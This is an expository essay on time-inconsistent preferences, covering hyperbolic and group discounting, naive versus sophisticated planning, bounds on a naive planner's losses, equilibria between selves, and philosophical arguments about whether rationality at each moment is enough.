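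If nothing has ripened or been eaten by the end of day 1, the raspberries will certainly be ripe the next day and are worth 16. One of the blackberries' three chances to ripen early has passed, and they are worth only 15.4, so the bird should switch to the raspberries. Dasgupta and Maskin call this a preference reversal, but they point out that the bird gains by switching and would not want to prevent it. In the terms used here it isn't a reversal, because the bird has learned that the blackberries didn't ripen on day 1. Its best policy from the start was to watch the blackberries and move if nothing was ripe on day 1.

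The bird becomes inconsistent if it can't observe the chance of early ripening and relies on an urge that evolved for typical bushes. In a laboratory, where food arrives after a fixed delay, the same urge makes it abandon the larger reward for no good reason. Dasgupta and Maskin think this explains experiments from the 1970s in which pigeons could peck a key that removed their later chance to switch. Few pigeons pecked it regularly in early rounds, and most of those that eventually did had often switched to the smaller reward. This pattern fits the idea that the birds gradually learned that their urge was a poor guide in the experiment. However, Dasgupta and Maskin were explaining results they already knew, and they say that a proper test would have to examine the decisions each species normally faces.

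### Groups of exponential discounters

A group can have a non-constant discount rate even when nothing is uncertain. The group described earlier, with one patient member (δ = 0.9) and one impatient member (δ = 0.5), averaged its members' discount weights. It planned to wait for 100 but then took 73 a day sooner.

The patient member wanted the 100 and the impatient member wanted the 73 throughout. The group's preference reverses because the patient member has relatively more effect on the group's weights at long delays, where the impatient member's weights are close to zero, and loses that advantage as the rewards get closer.

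The average discount function of a large enough group can be exactly hyperbolic. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) consider a population whose discount factors δ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of δᵗ is then 1/(1+t). This is Sozou's result in another form, because e^(−λ) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 when λ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1.

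The same mathematics describes a single agent unsure of its hazard rate and a group whose members discount at different rates. Each day the single agent survives is evidence for the lower hazard rates, and updating on it keeps the agent's preferences consistent. Waiting gives a group no evidence that its more patient members are right, so to be consistent it must agree to shift influence towards them as time passes.

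Millner and Heal prove in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016) that their rule is the only one that keeps such a group consistent. It multiplies each member's influence by that member's own discount factor δ every period. At the start, a member's weight on date t is δᵗ, which equals δˢ × δᵗ⁻ˢ. By time s, the member discounts date t by only δᵗ⁻ˢ, so multiplying their influence by δˢ restores the original weight.

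### Jackson and Yariv's impossibility result

Jackson and Yariv reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They assume that the members of a group share a common stream of consumption and all discount exponentially, but with different discount factors. The group ranks these streams with a collective utility function, and it must prefer one stream to another if every member does. Jackson and Yariv show that if the group is also time-consistent, in their sense of the term, its ranking must be that of a single member, who is in effect a dictator.

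Jackson and Yariv sketched the proof in a 2012 presentation. An earlier theorem of Koopmans implies that a group meeting their consistency condition must discount exponentially with a single δ. If no member has that δ, there are two streams that the members all rank in one order and the group ranks in the opposite order.

Suppose a group of two people compromises by averaging its members' discount factors. One member has δ = 0 and cares only about the first period, and the other has δ = 1 and counts all periods equally, so the group uses δ = 0.5. The group has to choose between a steady stream of 1, 1, 1 and an uneven one of 1.1, 0.4, 1.6. Both members prefer the uneven stream, the first by 1.1 to 1 and the second by 3.1 to 3. But the group values the uneven stream at 1.7 and the steady one at 1.75, so it chooses the steady one.

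Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv show that if no single member can outvote all the others, a voting rule will produce cycles for some sets of discount factors. For example, the group may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Jackson and Yariv's proof is sound, but Millner and Heal object to its definition of consistency, which requires the group's preferences to be both stationary and time-invariant. Together these imply time consistency, but a group can be time-consistent without either of them. The theorem rules out stationary preferences for a group that gives weight to more than one member. A group whose preferences aren't stationary must still give up either time invariance or time consistency, but it can choose which.

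The same objection applies to Jackson and Yariv's experiments, in which subjects chose payments on behalf of people with different discount factors. Three quarters of these "planners" showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent by the experimenters' measure. But as Millner and Heal point out, no subject faced the same choice again after time had passed. The experiments show that almost nobody's choices were stationary, which Jackson and Yariv's theorem predicts for anyone who takes more than one member of the group into account.

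Millner and Heal also reinterpret a study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues. That study strongly rejected a model in which households are both time-consistent and time-invariant, but it found considerable support for one in which each member's influence changes over time. Adams and colleagues took this as a sign of inconsistency, whereas Millner and Heal interpret many of these households as following a consistent plan.

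### What consistency costs the impatient member

In the example above, the members begin as equals, but shifting influence in this way leaves the impatient one with almost none after ten days. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, describes a similar result for groups whose members consume separately. In standard growth models, under any plan that is efficient from the starting date and gives weight to everyone, the less patient members' consumption eventually falls towards zero.

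Millner and Heal defend the consistent arrangement with a story about twins. Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient, inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who treats the sisters as equals at every date would now give Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already had her share. A planner who measures equality from the date of the inheritance would leave the money where it is.

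The argument is convincing for the twins because Ada received something in return for her later losses. It works less well for the pair choosing between 73 and 100. They share every reward, and if this is the only choice they face, the impatient member loses the decision on both days and gets nothing early in return. A longer plan might compensate that member with more spending near the start, but the rule shifts influence whether or not it does.

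The rule is also harder to defend when the group's membership changes. Millner and Heal give the example of a country that discovers oil and lets the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Later citizens have no obvious reason to accept shares of influence that depend on how long ago the oil was found. Millner and Heal think such a country will probably weigh its current citizens' opinions the same way in every period. If those opinions stay as divided as before, the country will then reverse its earlier plans. An AI built to represent many people's preferences would also have to choose between treating them equally at every date and keeping to its plans.

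### Borrowing, lending and unknown interest rates

Financial markets can make an agent discount money exponentially even if it doesn't discount utility that way. Suppose the 16 on Tuesday and the 30 on Wednesday are sums of money, and the agent can borrow or lend any amount at 5 per cent a day. If it wants as much as possible to spend on Tuesday, it should still choose the 30, because it can borrow 28.57 on Tuesday and use the 30 to repay the loan on Wednesday. If it prefers to spend on Wednesday, it should also choose the 30. The choice depends only on whether 30/(1+i) is more than 16, where i is the daily interest rate. This is true on both Monday and Tuesday for any rate below 87.5 per cent.

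This is the reasoning behind Miller and Yampolskiy's claim that an agent with access to credit discounts money at the interest rate. Their version of the 16-or-30 example is about money, so it works only if the agent cannot borrow on such terms. If the agent could lend at 5 per cent a day but had to pay 100 per cent to borrow, it could borrow only 15 on Tuesday against the 30. Its choice would then depend on its own time preference, and the reversal could return.

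Perfect credit makes the agent's choices between payments consistent, but the reversal can reappear in how the agent spends its money. Suppose the agent has 110 to spend over three days at zero interest, and its utility each day is the logarithm of what it spends. The best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights the agent gives each day. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the agent spends 60 on Monday and plans to spend 30 on Tuesday and 20 on Wednesday. On Tuesday its weights for the two remaining days are 1 and 1/2, so it spends 33.33 of the remaining 50 and leaves 16.67 for Wednesday.

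The market argument also assumes a fixed interest rate. If the rate changes from year to year on a known schedule, the agent's weights on money are no longer exponential. They remain consistent, though, because they are tied to calendar dates rather than to delays.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers the case in which nobody knows what the rate will be. He averages the discount factors that the possible rates imply, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the rate will be either 1 or 7 per cent a year for ever, with equal probability. A payment in 100 years is worth 0.37 of its face value at 1 per cent and less than 0.001 at 7 per cent, for an average of about 0.18. Discounting at the average rate of 4 per cent would give only 0.02. The effective rate starts at 4 per cent, falls to about 3.1 per cent after ten years,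 and is close to 1 per cent after a hundred. At long horizons the higher rate adds almost nothing to the average discount factor, so the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate.

Uncertainty about the discount rate lowers the rate for the distant future only if the uncertain rate is persistent, meaning that a high rate in one year makes a high rate in later years more likely. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) finds lower long-term rates in this case. If the rate were instead redrawn independently each year, each year's average discount factor would be the same, and the result would be exponential discounting at just under 4 per cent.

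Weitzman's argument has influenced policy. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) reports that Britain and France have adopted discount rates that decline with the horizon. A government that uses such a schedule will be consistent if it revises it as it learns about interest rates, but not if it restarts it each year.

Suppose a government with the beliefs above can choose between a benefit of 80 in year 90 and one of 100 in year 100. Today it values these at 16.3 and 18.4, so it prefers to wait for the 100. If it restarts the same discount schedule in year 90, it will value them at 80 and 70 and take the 80. If it has instead learned by then that the rate is 1 per cent, it will value the 100 at 90.5 and wait. If it has learned that the rate is 7 per cent, it will value the 100 at 49.7 and take the 80. Its best plan today is to wait only if the rate turns out to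 be low, so taking the 80 after learning that the rate is high would be consistent with that plan.

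## How an agent plans when its later choices will differ

On Monday, the hyperbolic agent from the earlier example wants to wait for the 30 on Wednesday, but on Tuesday it will take the 16. A naive agent plans as if its later selves will share its present preferences, so on Monday it expects to get the 30. A sophisticated agent foresees what its later selves will choose and takes those choices into account when it plans, so on Monday it knows it will end up with the 16. Both act on their present preferences at every step, unlike a resolute agent, which carries out its earlier plan even when it would now prefer not to.

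The distinction goes back to Strotz's 1955 article and Robert Pollak's *Consistent Planning* of 1968. According to Strotz, a person who foresees his own change of mind can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow, which economists now call sophisticated planning. Or he can make a commitment, an action that removes or penalises a choice his later self would otherwise make. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning because he becomes short-sighted in the evenings.

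On Monday the agent values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8, so a sophisticated agent would give up as much as 2 units of Monday's utility for a commitment that makes the 16 unavailable. A naive agent wouldn't give up any, because it already expects to wait. A time-consistent agent wouldn't either, because it will make the choice it now wants.

### A report due within four Saturdays

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares these agents on a task that each must do exactly once. A person who goes to the cinema every Saturday has to miss one of the next four films to write a report. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. Suppose the person counts anything later than today at half its value, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

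A consistent agent that counts all four weeks equally writes the report in week 1, when it costs 3. The table shows what the other two agents do.

| Week | Cost of writing now | What the naive agent expects waiting to cost | Naive agent | What the sophisticated agent expects waiting to cost | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5, by writing in week 2 | Waits | 2.5, by writing in week 2 | Waits |
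| 2 | 5 | 4, by writing in week 3 | Waits | 6.5, by writing in week 4 | Writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5, by writing in week 4 | Waits | 6.5, by writing in week 4 | Would wait |
| 4 | 13 | Cannot wait | Writes | Cannot wait | Would write |

Each week, the naive agent sees writing next week as less of a sacrifice than writing now, and it expects to be willing to write then. It keeps putting the work off and so misses the best film.

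The sophisticated agent reasons backward from week 4, when it would have to write the report. In week 3 it would compare 8 now with half of 13, which is 6.5, and put the report off. Waiting in week 2 would therefore delay the report until week 4. Since 6.5 is more than 5, the agent will write the report in week 2. In week 1 it can rely on this, and half of 5 is less than 3, so it waits one week.

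O'Donoghue and Rabin call a strategy perception-perfect if the agent always does what is best given its present preferences and its beliefs about its later behaviour. The lecture notes *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) write such a strategy as a list, with Y for doing the task in a given week and N for waiting. The consistent agent's list is (Y, Y, Y, Y), the naive agent's is (N, N, N, Y) and the sophisticated agent's is (N, Y, N, Y). The sophisticated agent does the task in week 2 because it predicts that, if it waited, it would wait again in week 3.

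The sophisticated agent still has a higher total cost than the consistent one, 5 instead of 3. But its week 1 self weights the costs of the four weeks as 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5, and the agent gets the lowest of these, 2.5. Only the naive agent ends up with an outcome that its first self would have refused.

### The same films as a reward

Now suppose the person has a coupon for one film and can't afford any others. The values 3, 5, 8 and 13 become rewards, and the consistent agent waits for the 13.

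The naive agent also plans to wait for the 13, which it values at 6.5, more than the 3 it could take in week 1 or the 5 in week 2. In week 3 it takes the 8, because 8 is more than 6.5.

The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the film worth 8 in week 3. In week 2, waiting would therefore be worth only half of 8, or 4, so it would take the film worth 5. In week 1, waiting is worth only half of 5, or 2.5, so it uses the coupon on the worst film, which is worth 3. The sophisticated agent does worse than the naive agent even by the weights of the first self, which values the naive agent's film at 4.

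Each self chooses correctly given what later selves will do, including the week 1 self that takes the 3. But no self can rely on the next one to wait. A simple commitment solves this. If the agent can make the coupon invalid in week 3, the week 2 self will compare 5 with 6.5 and wait. The week 1 self will then wait too, and would pay up to 3.5 for the arrangement.

O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude from such cases that a small bias towards the present can do severe harm only to naive people when an activity's costs are immediate, and only to sophisticated people when its rewards are immediate. *Getting Rational Now or Later*, an online commentary on their paper, advises people to be realistic about their future selves when facing immediate costs and idealistic when facing immediate rewards. This advice seems hard to follow, because an agent that has worked out that it will give in during week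 3 can't just decide to believe otherwise. The designer of an artificial agent could choose its planning method, but would need to know in advance which kind of task the agent will face.

### Whether foresight makes an agent save more

Foresight sometimes makes no difference to what an agent does. The hyperbolic agent with 110 to spend over three days spent 60 on Monday, then spent more on Tuesday than it had planned. A sophisticated agent foresees the overspending but also spends 60 on Monday. With logarithmic utility, the overspending lowers the value of Monday's savings by the same amount however much the agent saves, so foreseeing it gives the agent no reason to save more or less.

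Pollak proved that this holds for logarithmic utility. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) extends the result to a family of utility functions with a parameter θ, which measures how strongly the agent resists moving spending from one date to another. Logarithmic utility has θ = 1. When θ is above 1, the sophisticated agent saves more than the naive one, and when θ is below 1, it saves less, whatever discount function they share. With θ = 2, for example, the agent with 110 would spend 48.15 on Monday if naive and 48.08 if sophisticated. With θ = 0.5, it would spend 80.82 if naive and 81.15 if sophisticated.

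An agent that expects its later selves to spend its savings badly has a reason to save less, because each unit saved will do less good. It also has a reason to save more, because the bad spending will leave it worse off later, when an extra unit will be more valuable. The second effect is stronger when θ is above 1. Groneck and colleagues find that this rule can fail once the agent has a risky income or cannot borrow freely, so we can't assume that foresight makes an inconsistent agent more prudent.

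### How much a naive planner can lose

The report had a deadline, but without one a naive agent may never act. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can, at each step, either take a reward and get nothing more or wait for a slightly larger one. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. The agent has a fixed look-ahead of two steps, so it counts only the current reward and the next.

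At step 1 the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it moves on, intending to take the 2/3. At step 2 it can also see the 3/4, so it moves on again. It keeps moving on forever and receives nothing. An exponential agent with δ = 0.9 would stop at step 3, because waiting for the 4/5 would be worth 0.72, less than the 0.75 it can have immediately.

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, ask how badly a naive agent can do on tasks that it must eventually finish. They represent a task as a network of states joined by steps, each with a cost. At every state, the agent looks for the path to the goal with the lowest total cost, counting the next step's cost b times as heavily as the costs of later steps, where b = 1/β. It takes the first step of that path and then recalculates. They measure the agent's performance by dividing the total unweighted cost of the route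 it takes by that of the lowest-cost route.

They start from a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off sending a package. Suppose that sending it takes 10 units of effort, each day's delay causes a loss equal to 1 unit, and b = 1.2. Sending it today feels like 12 and sending it tomorrow like 11, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way every day. If the last possible day is the thirtieth, the agent ends up 29 units worse off than if it had sent the package on the first day, although it overweights the present by only a fifth.

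The loss can be far larger if the cost of finishing grows. Suppose that b = 2, that postponing is free, and that finishing costs 1 at first and 1.9 times as much after each postponement. At every state, the agent judges the cost of finishing at the next step to be 5 per cent lower than the cost of finishing now, so it postpones. After ten postponements, finishing costs 613. The agent will keep postponing with any growth factor below b, so the ratio of the cost it incurs to the lowest possible cost can grow exponentially with the length of the task. The report was a short example of this, with a cost that rose by a factor of about 1.6 each week.

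Kleinberg and Oren also prove a converse. If a naive agent's costs are exponentially larger than necessary, the task must contain a long chain of states, each with a separate route to the goal, which gives the agent many successive chances to postpone.

This suggests that removing some of those chances might help, and they give an example. A student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week with no project costs her 1, a week with one project costs 4, and a week with both costs 9. Passing the course is worth 16. Since b = 2, she halves later costs and rewards when comparing them with immediate costs, so she counts the reward as 8. She does nothing in week 1. In week 2, she can do one project then and the other in week 3, at a perceived cost of 4 + 4/2 = 6, or leave both to week 3, at a perceived cost of 1 + 9/2 = 5.5. She leaves both to week 3, when the work costs 9, which is more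 than 8, and she drops the course.

If the teacher requires one project by the end of week 2, the student does one then and the other in week 3. A sophisticated student would do the first project in week 2 even without the deadline, because she would know that leaving both until the end means dropping the course.

### Nearly consistent weights

Kleinberg and Oren's exponential losses are possible for any b above 1, however close. That might suggest that even rounding errors in an agent's discount weights could ruin it. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on the damage. They define regret as the difference between what the first self could have had if every later self had followed its plan and what it gets from a naive agent's actual behaviour, both measured with the first self's weights. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then

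regret ≤ the sum, over each time k before T, of |w(k, t) − w(k+1, t)| added up over all later dates t.

As before, w(k, t) is the weight given at time k to a reward at date t. The first self can gain nothing from date T onward. If there is no such date, we can choose T late enough that the first self can gain at most ε from then on, and add ε to the bound. Only the proportions of the weights matter, so we can scale the weights used at each later time to make the differences as small as possible. For a consistent agent, this reduces the differences to zero.

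The bound is reassuring for agents that discount exponentially but can calculate only a limited number of steps ahead. With δ = 0.9 and a look-ahead of 50 steps, the regret is below 0.06 out of a possible total of nearly 10. With ten steps, the bound is about 2.3 out of 6.5. For the agent that postpones for ever, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because no reward exceeds 1. That agent's weights drop from 1 to 0 at the end of its look-ahead, whereas the exponential agent's weights are already small at the end of its own.

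The two results are compatible because a slight inconsistency is harmless over a few steps but not necessarily over many. For an agent with β = 0.99 and δ = 1, each step adds only 0.01 to the bound, but after 100 steps the bound is as large as the largest possible reward. In Kleinberg and Oren's task, the same agent could expend up to about 2.7 times the minimum effort after 100 postponements and about 23,000 times after 1,000.

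### What sophistication changes

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a sophisticated agent never incurs more than b times the minimum cost, however long the task. The proof works back from the goal. At any state, the agent could take the first step of the minimum-cost path, and it knows what cost it would incur afterwards. If it chooses a different step, that step must look at least as good. Its total cost is therefore at most the sum of b times the cost of the first step on the minimum-cost path and the cost it would incur after that step. If the cost after that step is at most b times the minimum from there, the agent's total cost is at most b times the minimum from its current state. In the report example, the sophisticated agent incurred a cost of 5, less than twice the minimum of 3.

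This guarantee concerns the worst case, so a sophisticated agent can still do worse than a naive one on a particular task. Suppose b = 2 and the agent can either pay 201.8 later or pay 100 now. If it pays 100 now, it can finish by paying 1 at the next step or 1.9 at the step after that.

- The naive agent values the first option at 201.8 and the second at 200 + 1 = 201, so it pays the 100. At the next step an immediate 1 feels like 2, so it puts off finishing and pays the 1.9. Its total is 101.9.
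- The sophisticated agent foresees this small delay and values the second option at 200 + 1.9 = 201.9. It chooses to pay 201.8 later.

The agent forecast correctly, but it was already so close to choosing badly that a difference of 0.9 was enough to make it do so.

The guarantee also requires the agent to know how biased it is. Suppose the true b is 2 but the agent believes it is 1.9, and the cost of finishing rises by a factor of 1.95 per step. The agent expects its next self to finish at once, because it thinks that self will multiply immediate costs by only 1.9 and so find waiting slightly worse. Finishing one step later therefore seems better than finishing now, so the agent waits, and it does the same at the next step. Kleinberg and colleagues show that agents which underestimate their bias, even slightly, can do exponentially badly, like fully naive ones. An agent that overestimates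 its bias, believing it to be b′, never incurs more than b′ times the minimum cost, so an agent unsure of its bias is safer guessing high.

Foresight also makes an agent harder to motivate, and a larger reward can stop it from starting. In one of their examples, again with b = 2, immediate costs count double. Starting a task costs 3, and the agent can then finish at once for 3 or one step later for 5. If the reward at the end is 9, the agent would give up after delaying, because the cost of 5 would then feel like 10. It foresees that it would therefore finish at once, so the whole task looks like 6 + 3 = 9 and it starts. If the reward is 10, it would no longer give up after delaying. It foresees that it would delay and finish for 5, so the task looks like 6 + 5 = 11 and it doesn't start unless the reward rises to 11.

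When the agent collects rewards instead of incurring costs, the guarantees are reversed, as O'Donoghue and Rabin's cinema example suggests. Suppose the reward starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 with each step the agent waits, reaching 613 after ten steps. With b = 2, the sophisticated agent takes the 1 immediately, while the naive agent waits until the second-to-last step and gets 323. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the maximum, but a sophisticated one may collect only an exponentially small fraction of it. They also show that removing a small share of the available steps can always reduce the worst-case loss from exponential to polynomial.

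### A game between selves

A sophisticated agent's present self is like a player in a game against its later selves. Lattimore and Hutter formalize this as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses only that step's action and values the resulting rewards with the weights the agent has at that time.

In one example, the first self weights the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. The second self weights the rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. At step 1, the first self can take a reward of 4 and end the game, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, the second self can take 3 at step 2 and nothing at step 3, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

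| Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | No choice to make |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self most prefers the rewards 1, 1, 3, which it values at 9. But if it continues, the second self will choose 1, 3, 0, which is worth only 5 to the first self. A sophisticated agent therefore takes the sure 8, while a naive agent would continue in the hope of 9 and get 5.

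Lattimore and Hutter show that a sophisticated agent isn't always maximising reward under some other fixed set of weights. Suppose the second self's reward of 3 is cut to 1, so that the middle row becomes 1, 1, 0. The second self now values that row at 3 and prefers the bottom one, which the first self values at 9, so the first self continues. The agent used to choose 4, 0, 0 over 1, 1, 3 and now does the opposite, although neither of those options has changed. No single set of weights can make each option strictly better than the other.

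### Tasks without a last step

In these finite tasks, the sophisticated agent can start from the last step and work backwards. An agent that may live forever has no last step, but its selves can still look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no self gains by departing from, given what all later selves will do. Pollak and others had found such policies in versions of Strotz's model. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists for any set of weights, including weights that change with age, under two assumptions.

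First, the agent has a finite number of possible actions and observations at each step, and its rewards lie between 0 and 1. Second, for every self, the total value of all rewards after a given date must shrink towards zero as that date moves later, whatever policy the agent follows. This is always true if the weights have a finite sum. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1+kt) have an infinite sum, so for them the theorem covers only environments in which the rewards themselves dwindle.

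The proof first cuts the environment off after some number of steps by setting all later rewards to zero. The shortened game has a last step, so working backwards from it gives an equilibrium policy. Repeating this with later and later cut-offs produces an infinite sequence of policies. Because the agent has only finitely many actions and observations, infinitely many of these policies must prescribe the same actions at step 1. Among those, infinitely many must also prescribe the same actions at step 2, and so on. Together, these shared actions define a policy for the endless game. If some self could gain by departing from this policy, it could also gain by departing from the equilibrium of a shortened game with a late enough cut-off, because rewards after the cut-off hardly matter. This is impossible, since no self can gain by departing from an equilibrium.

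The endless-postponement example has two equilibria, which the theorem allows. If the next self will take its reward, the present self prefers to wait for it. If the next self will wait, waiting would bring the present self no reward within the two steps it considers, so it takes the one it has. The selves must therefore alternate between taking and waiting. The agent gets 1/2 at step 1 if the selves at odd steps take the reward, and 2/3 at step 2 if those at even steps do.

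A known final step would determine what each self does. The last self takes its reward, the one before it waits, and the choices keep alternating back to the start. The agent then gets 2/3 if the number of steps is even and 1/2 if it is odd, even when the end is a million steps away.

When there is no final step, Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose between the equilibria, since it moves first, and that it should move on to get the 2/3. But the second self can reason the same way, and it prefers the equilibrium in which the odd-numbered selves take the reward, because that would give it 3/4 at step 3. If every self picks the equilibrium it likes best, each moves on and the agent again receives nothing. Lattimore and Hutter leave open how an agent should choose between equilibria, and count the problem as another reason to build agents with consistent weights.

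## Whether rationality at each moment is enough

An agent that must plan around its later selves has good reason to wish that its preferences were consistent. It doesn't follow that the agent is irrational. Miller and Yampolskiy hold that it need not be, and their argument comes down to three premises:

1. An agent is rational if its preferences are complete, reflexive and transitive and it chooses what it most prefers.
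2. These conditions apply to the preferences an agent has at one time.
3. An agent whose preferences reverse can meet the conditions at every time.

Preferences are complete if the agent can rank any two options, counting a tie as a ranking. They are reflexive if the agent regards every option as at least as good as itself. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Miller and Yampolskiy take this definition from economics. They don't state the premise about one time, but imply it when they compare the agent on two days to two people. To support the comparison, they quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who in 1994 described a person's history as "a succession of separate selves, which may have incompatible preferences".

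The last premise is the easiest to check. On Monday the hyperbolic agent gives each dated reward a number and ranks the rewards by their numbers, so its ranking is complete, reflexive and transitive. On Tuesday the numbers are different, but the new ranking has the same properties. A contradiction appears only if we combine the two days' rankings into one. The argument doesn't cover agents whose rankings lack these properties on a single day, such as groups whose votes produce cycles.

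It also covers naive agents less well than sophisticated ones, because the definition concerns preferences and leaves out beliefs. A naive agent that has taken the smaller reward every Tuesday for a year, and still expects to wait for the larger one next Tuesday, is ignoring its evidence. We can call that irrational without comparing its preferences on different days.

### How much the economists' definition permits

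An agent can satisfy the definition while wanting almost anything. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man who cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. The man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, because the longer ordeal is more than a year away. He has no false beliefs, and his preferences are complete and transitive. Parfit still finds him irrational, since it is hard to see how a pain could matter half as much just because it comes after 53 weeks instead of 52.

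This man also reverses his preferences. Today he counts the three weeks as one and a half, which is less than two. Two months from now, both ordeals will fall within the year, and he will wish he had chosen the shorter one. But Parfit objects to the arbitrary line, not to the reversal. He says the common attitude, in which concern declines gradually with distance in time, is perhaps defensible. By that standard, hyperbolic discounting does better than quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which applies an extra penalty to everything after the current period, whose length the modeller chooses.

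A stronger definition of rationality could also require choices to fit together over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes cases in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly, although each choice seems well suited to them. A synchronic requirement governs how things ought to be at one time, and a diachronic requirement governs how they ought to be across time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic if someone can violate it without violating any synchronic requirement. If Monday's self and Tuesday's self are both faultless, a requirement of time consistency would have to be irreducibly diachronic. Miller and Yampolskiy's argument therefore depends on there being no such requirement.

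### Treating selves as separate people

Parfit gives one reason to doubt that rationality requires consistency over time. He compares two theories of what a person has most reason to do. Under the self-interest theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would be best for him over his whole life, with every part counting equally. Under the present-aim theory, what he has most reason to do depends on what he wants when he acts.

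Parfit objects that the self-interest theory treats persons and times differently without explaining why. It lets an agent favour himself over other people but not the present over other times. A morality that requires impartiality about both is at least uniform, and so is a theory that requires impartiality about neither. The word "now" picks out a time as "I" picks out a person, and anyone deciding what to do is asking "What shall I do now?" Parfit argues that if reasons can be relative to the agent, they can also be relative to the moment of acting.

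On the simplest version of the present-aim theory, people have most reason to do whatever best fulfils their present desires. The agent should then take the 16 on Tuesday, whatever it wanted on Monday. But Parfit rejects this version because it could make any act rational. In the version he prefers, some desires are irrational and reason may require others, possibly including an equal concern for all parts of one's life. So Parfit supports the premise that rationality concerns one time, but not the premise that any complete and transitive ranking is enough.

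In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden turns the separation of selves into a general principle. He holds that the attitudes you ought to have now don't directly depend on your attitudes at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's.

Hedden starts with an apparent counterexample to his view. Fickle Frank, a physicist, changes his mind about the interpretation of quantum mechanics between breakfast and tea, without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, but physicists who disagree with one another do not. Hedden argues that this is because the physicists have different evidence, while Frank's stays the same all day, and that the physicists would also have to agree if they shared all their evidence.

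Hedden's main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a traveller enters a teletransporter in New York, which destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the traveller. Hedden says we don't need to settle this to know what the Los Angeles duplicate should believe, because that depends only on her evidence. He concludes that requirements of rationality should not refer to being the same person over time. The question of identity is a practical one for software agents that their operators can copy.

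Hedden limits that paper to beliefs, and its argument doesn't automatically extend to preferences. Frank is irrational because one body of evidence can't support all the views he held. The hyperbolic agent gives the wait from Tuesday to Wednesday one weight on Monday and another on Tuesday. If there were a single correct weight, the agent would be wrong on at least one of those days. Miller and Yampolskiy are right only if there is no correct weight, or if the correct weight depends on the day the agent judges from.

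Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, adapts an example of Parfit's about preferences that change over time. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist who knows he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a binding contract now to give $50,000 of it to the left, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to the right. At 20 he prefers to sign regardless of what he will do at 60, and at 60 he will prefer to give to the right regardless of whether he signed. The two gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

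Hedden rejects the argument that the young man's preferences are irrational because they leave him no way to avoid a mistake. On this argument, he ought to sign, ought to give, and ought not to do both. Hedden replies that an agent's options at any time are only the decisions it can make at that time. The young man cannot decide what he will do at 60, so he never has the option of choosing both actions together, and it makes no sense to say that he ought or ought not to choose them both. Hedden compares him to two people in a prisoner's dilemma, whom we don't usually call irrational as a pair. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if neither had.

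### Where later selves differ from other people

The comparison with prisoners is harder to accept when all of an agent's selves agree about what would have been better. The sophisticated film-goer spent her coupon on the worst film, worth 3, because she foresaw that her later selves would not wait for the best one, worth 13. Yet all her selves would rather have had the best film, since the selves of the first three weeks value it at 6.5 and the last at 13, while none values the film she saw at more than 3. An objector can therefore criticize the outcome without siding with one self against another, whereas in the choice between 16 and 30 the objector has to side with Monday against Tuesday.

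Two people who disagree can often go their separate ways, but a person's earlier and later selves can't, because they share a body and the later selves inherit the money, debts and contracts that earlier ones leave them. An earlier self can also usually foresee what a later one will want, and sometimes prevent it. Christine Korsgaard makes a related point against Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She argues that a person's unity has practical grounds, because someone with conflicting motives still does only one thing and so has to resolve the conflict somehow.

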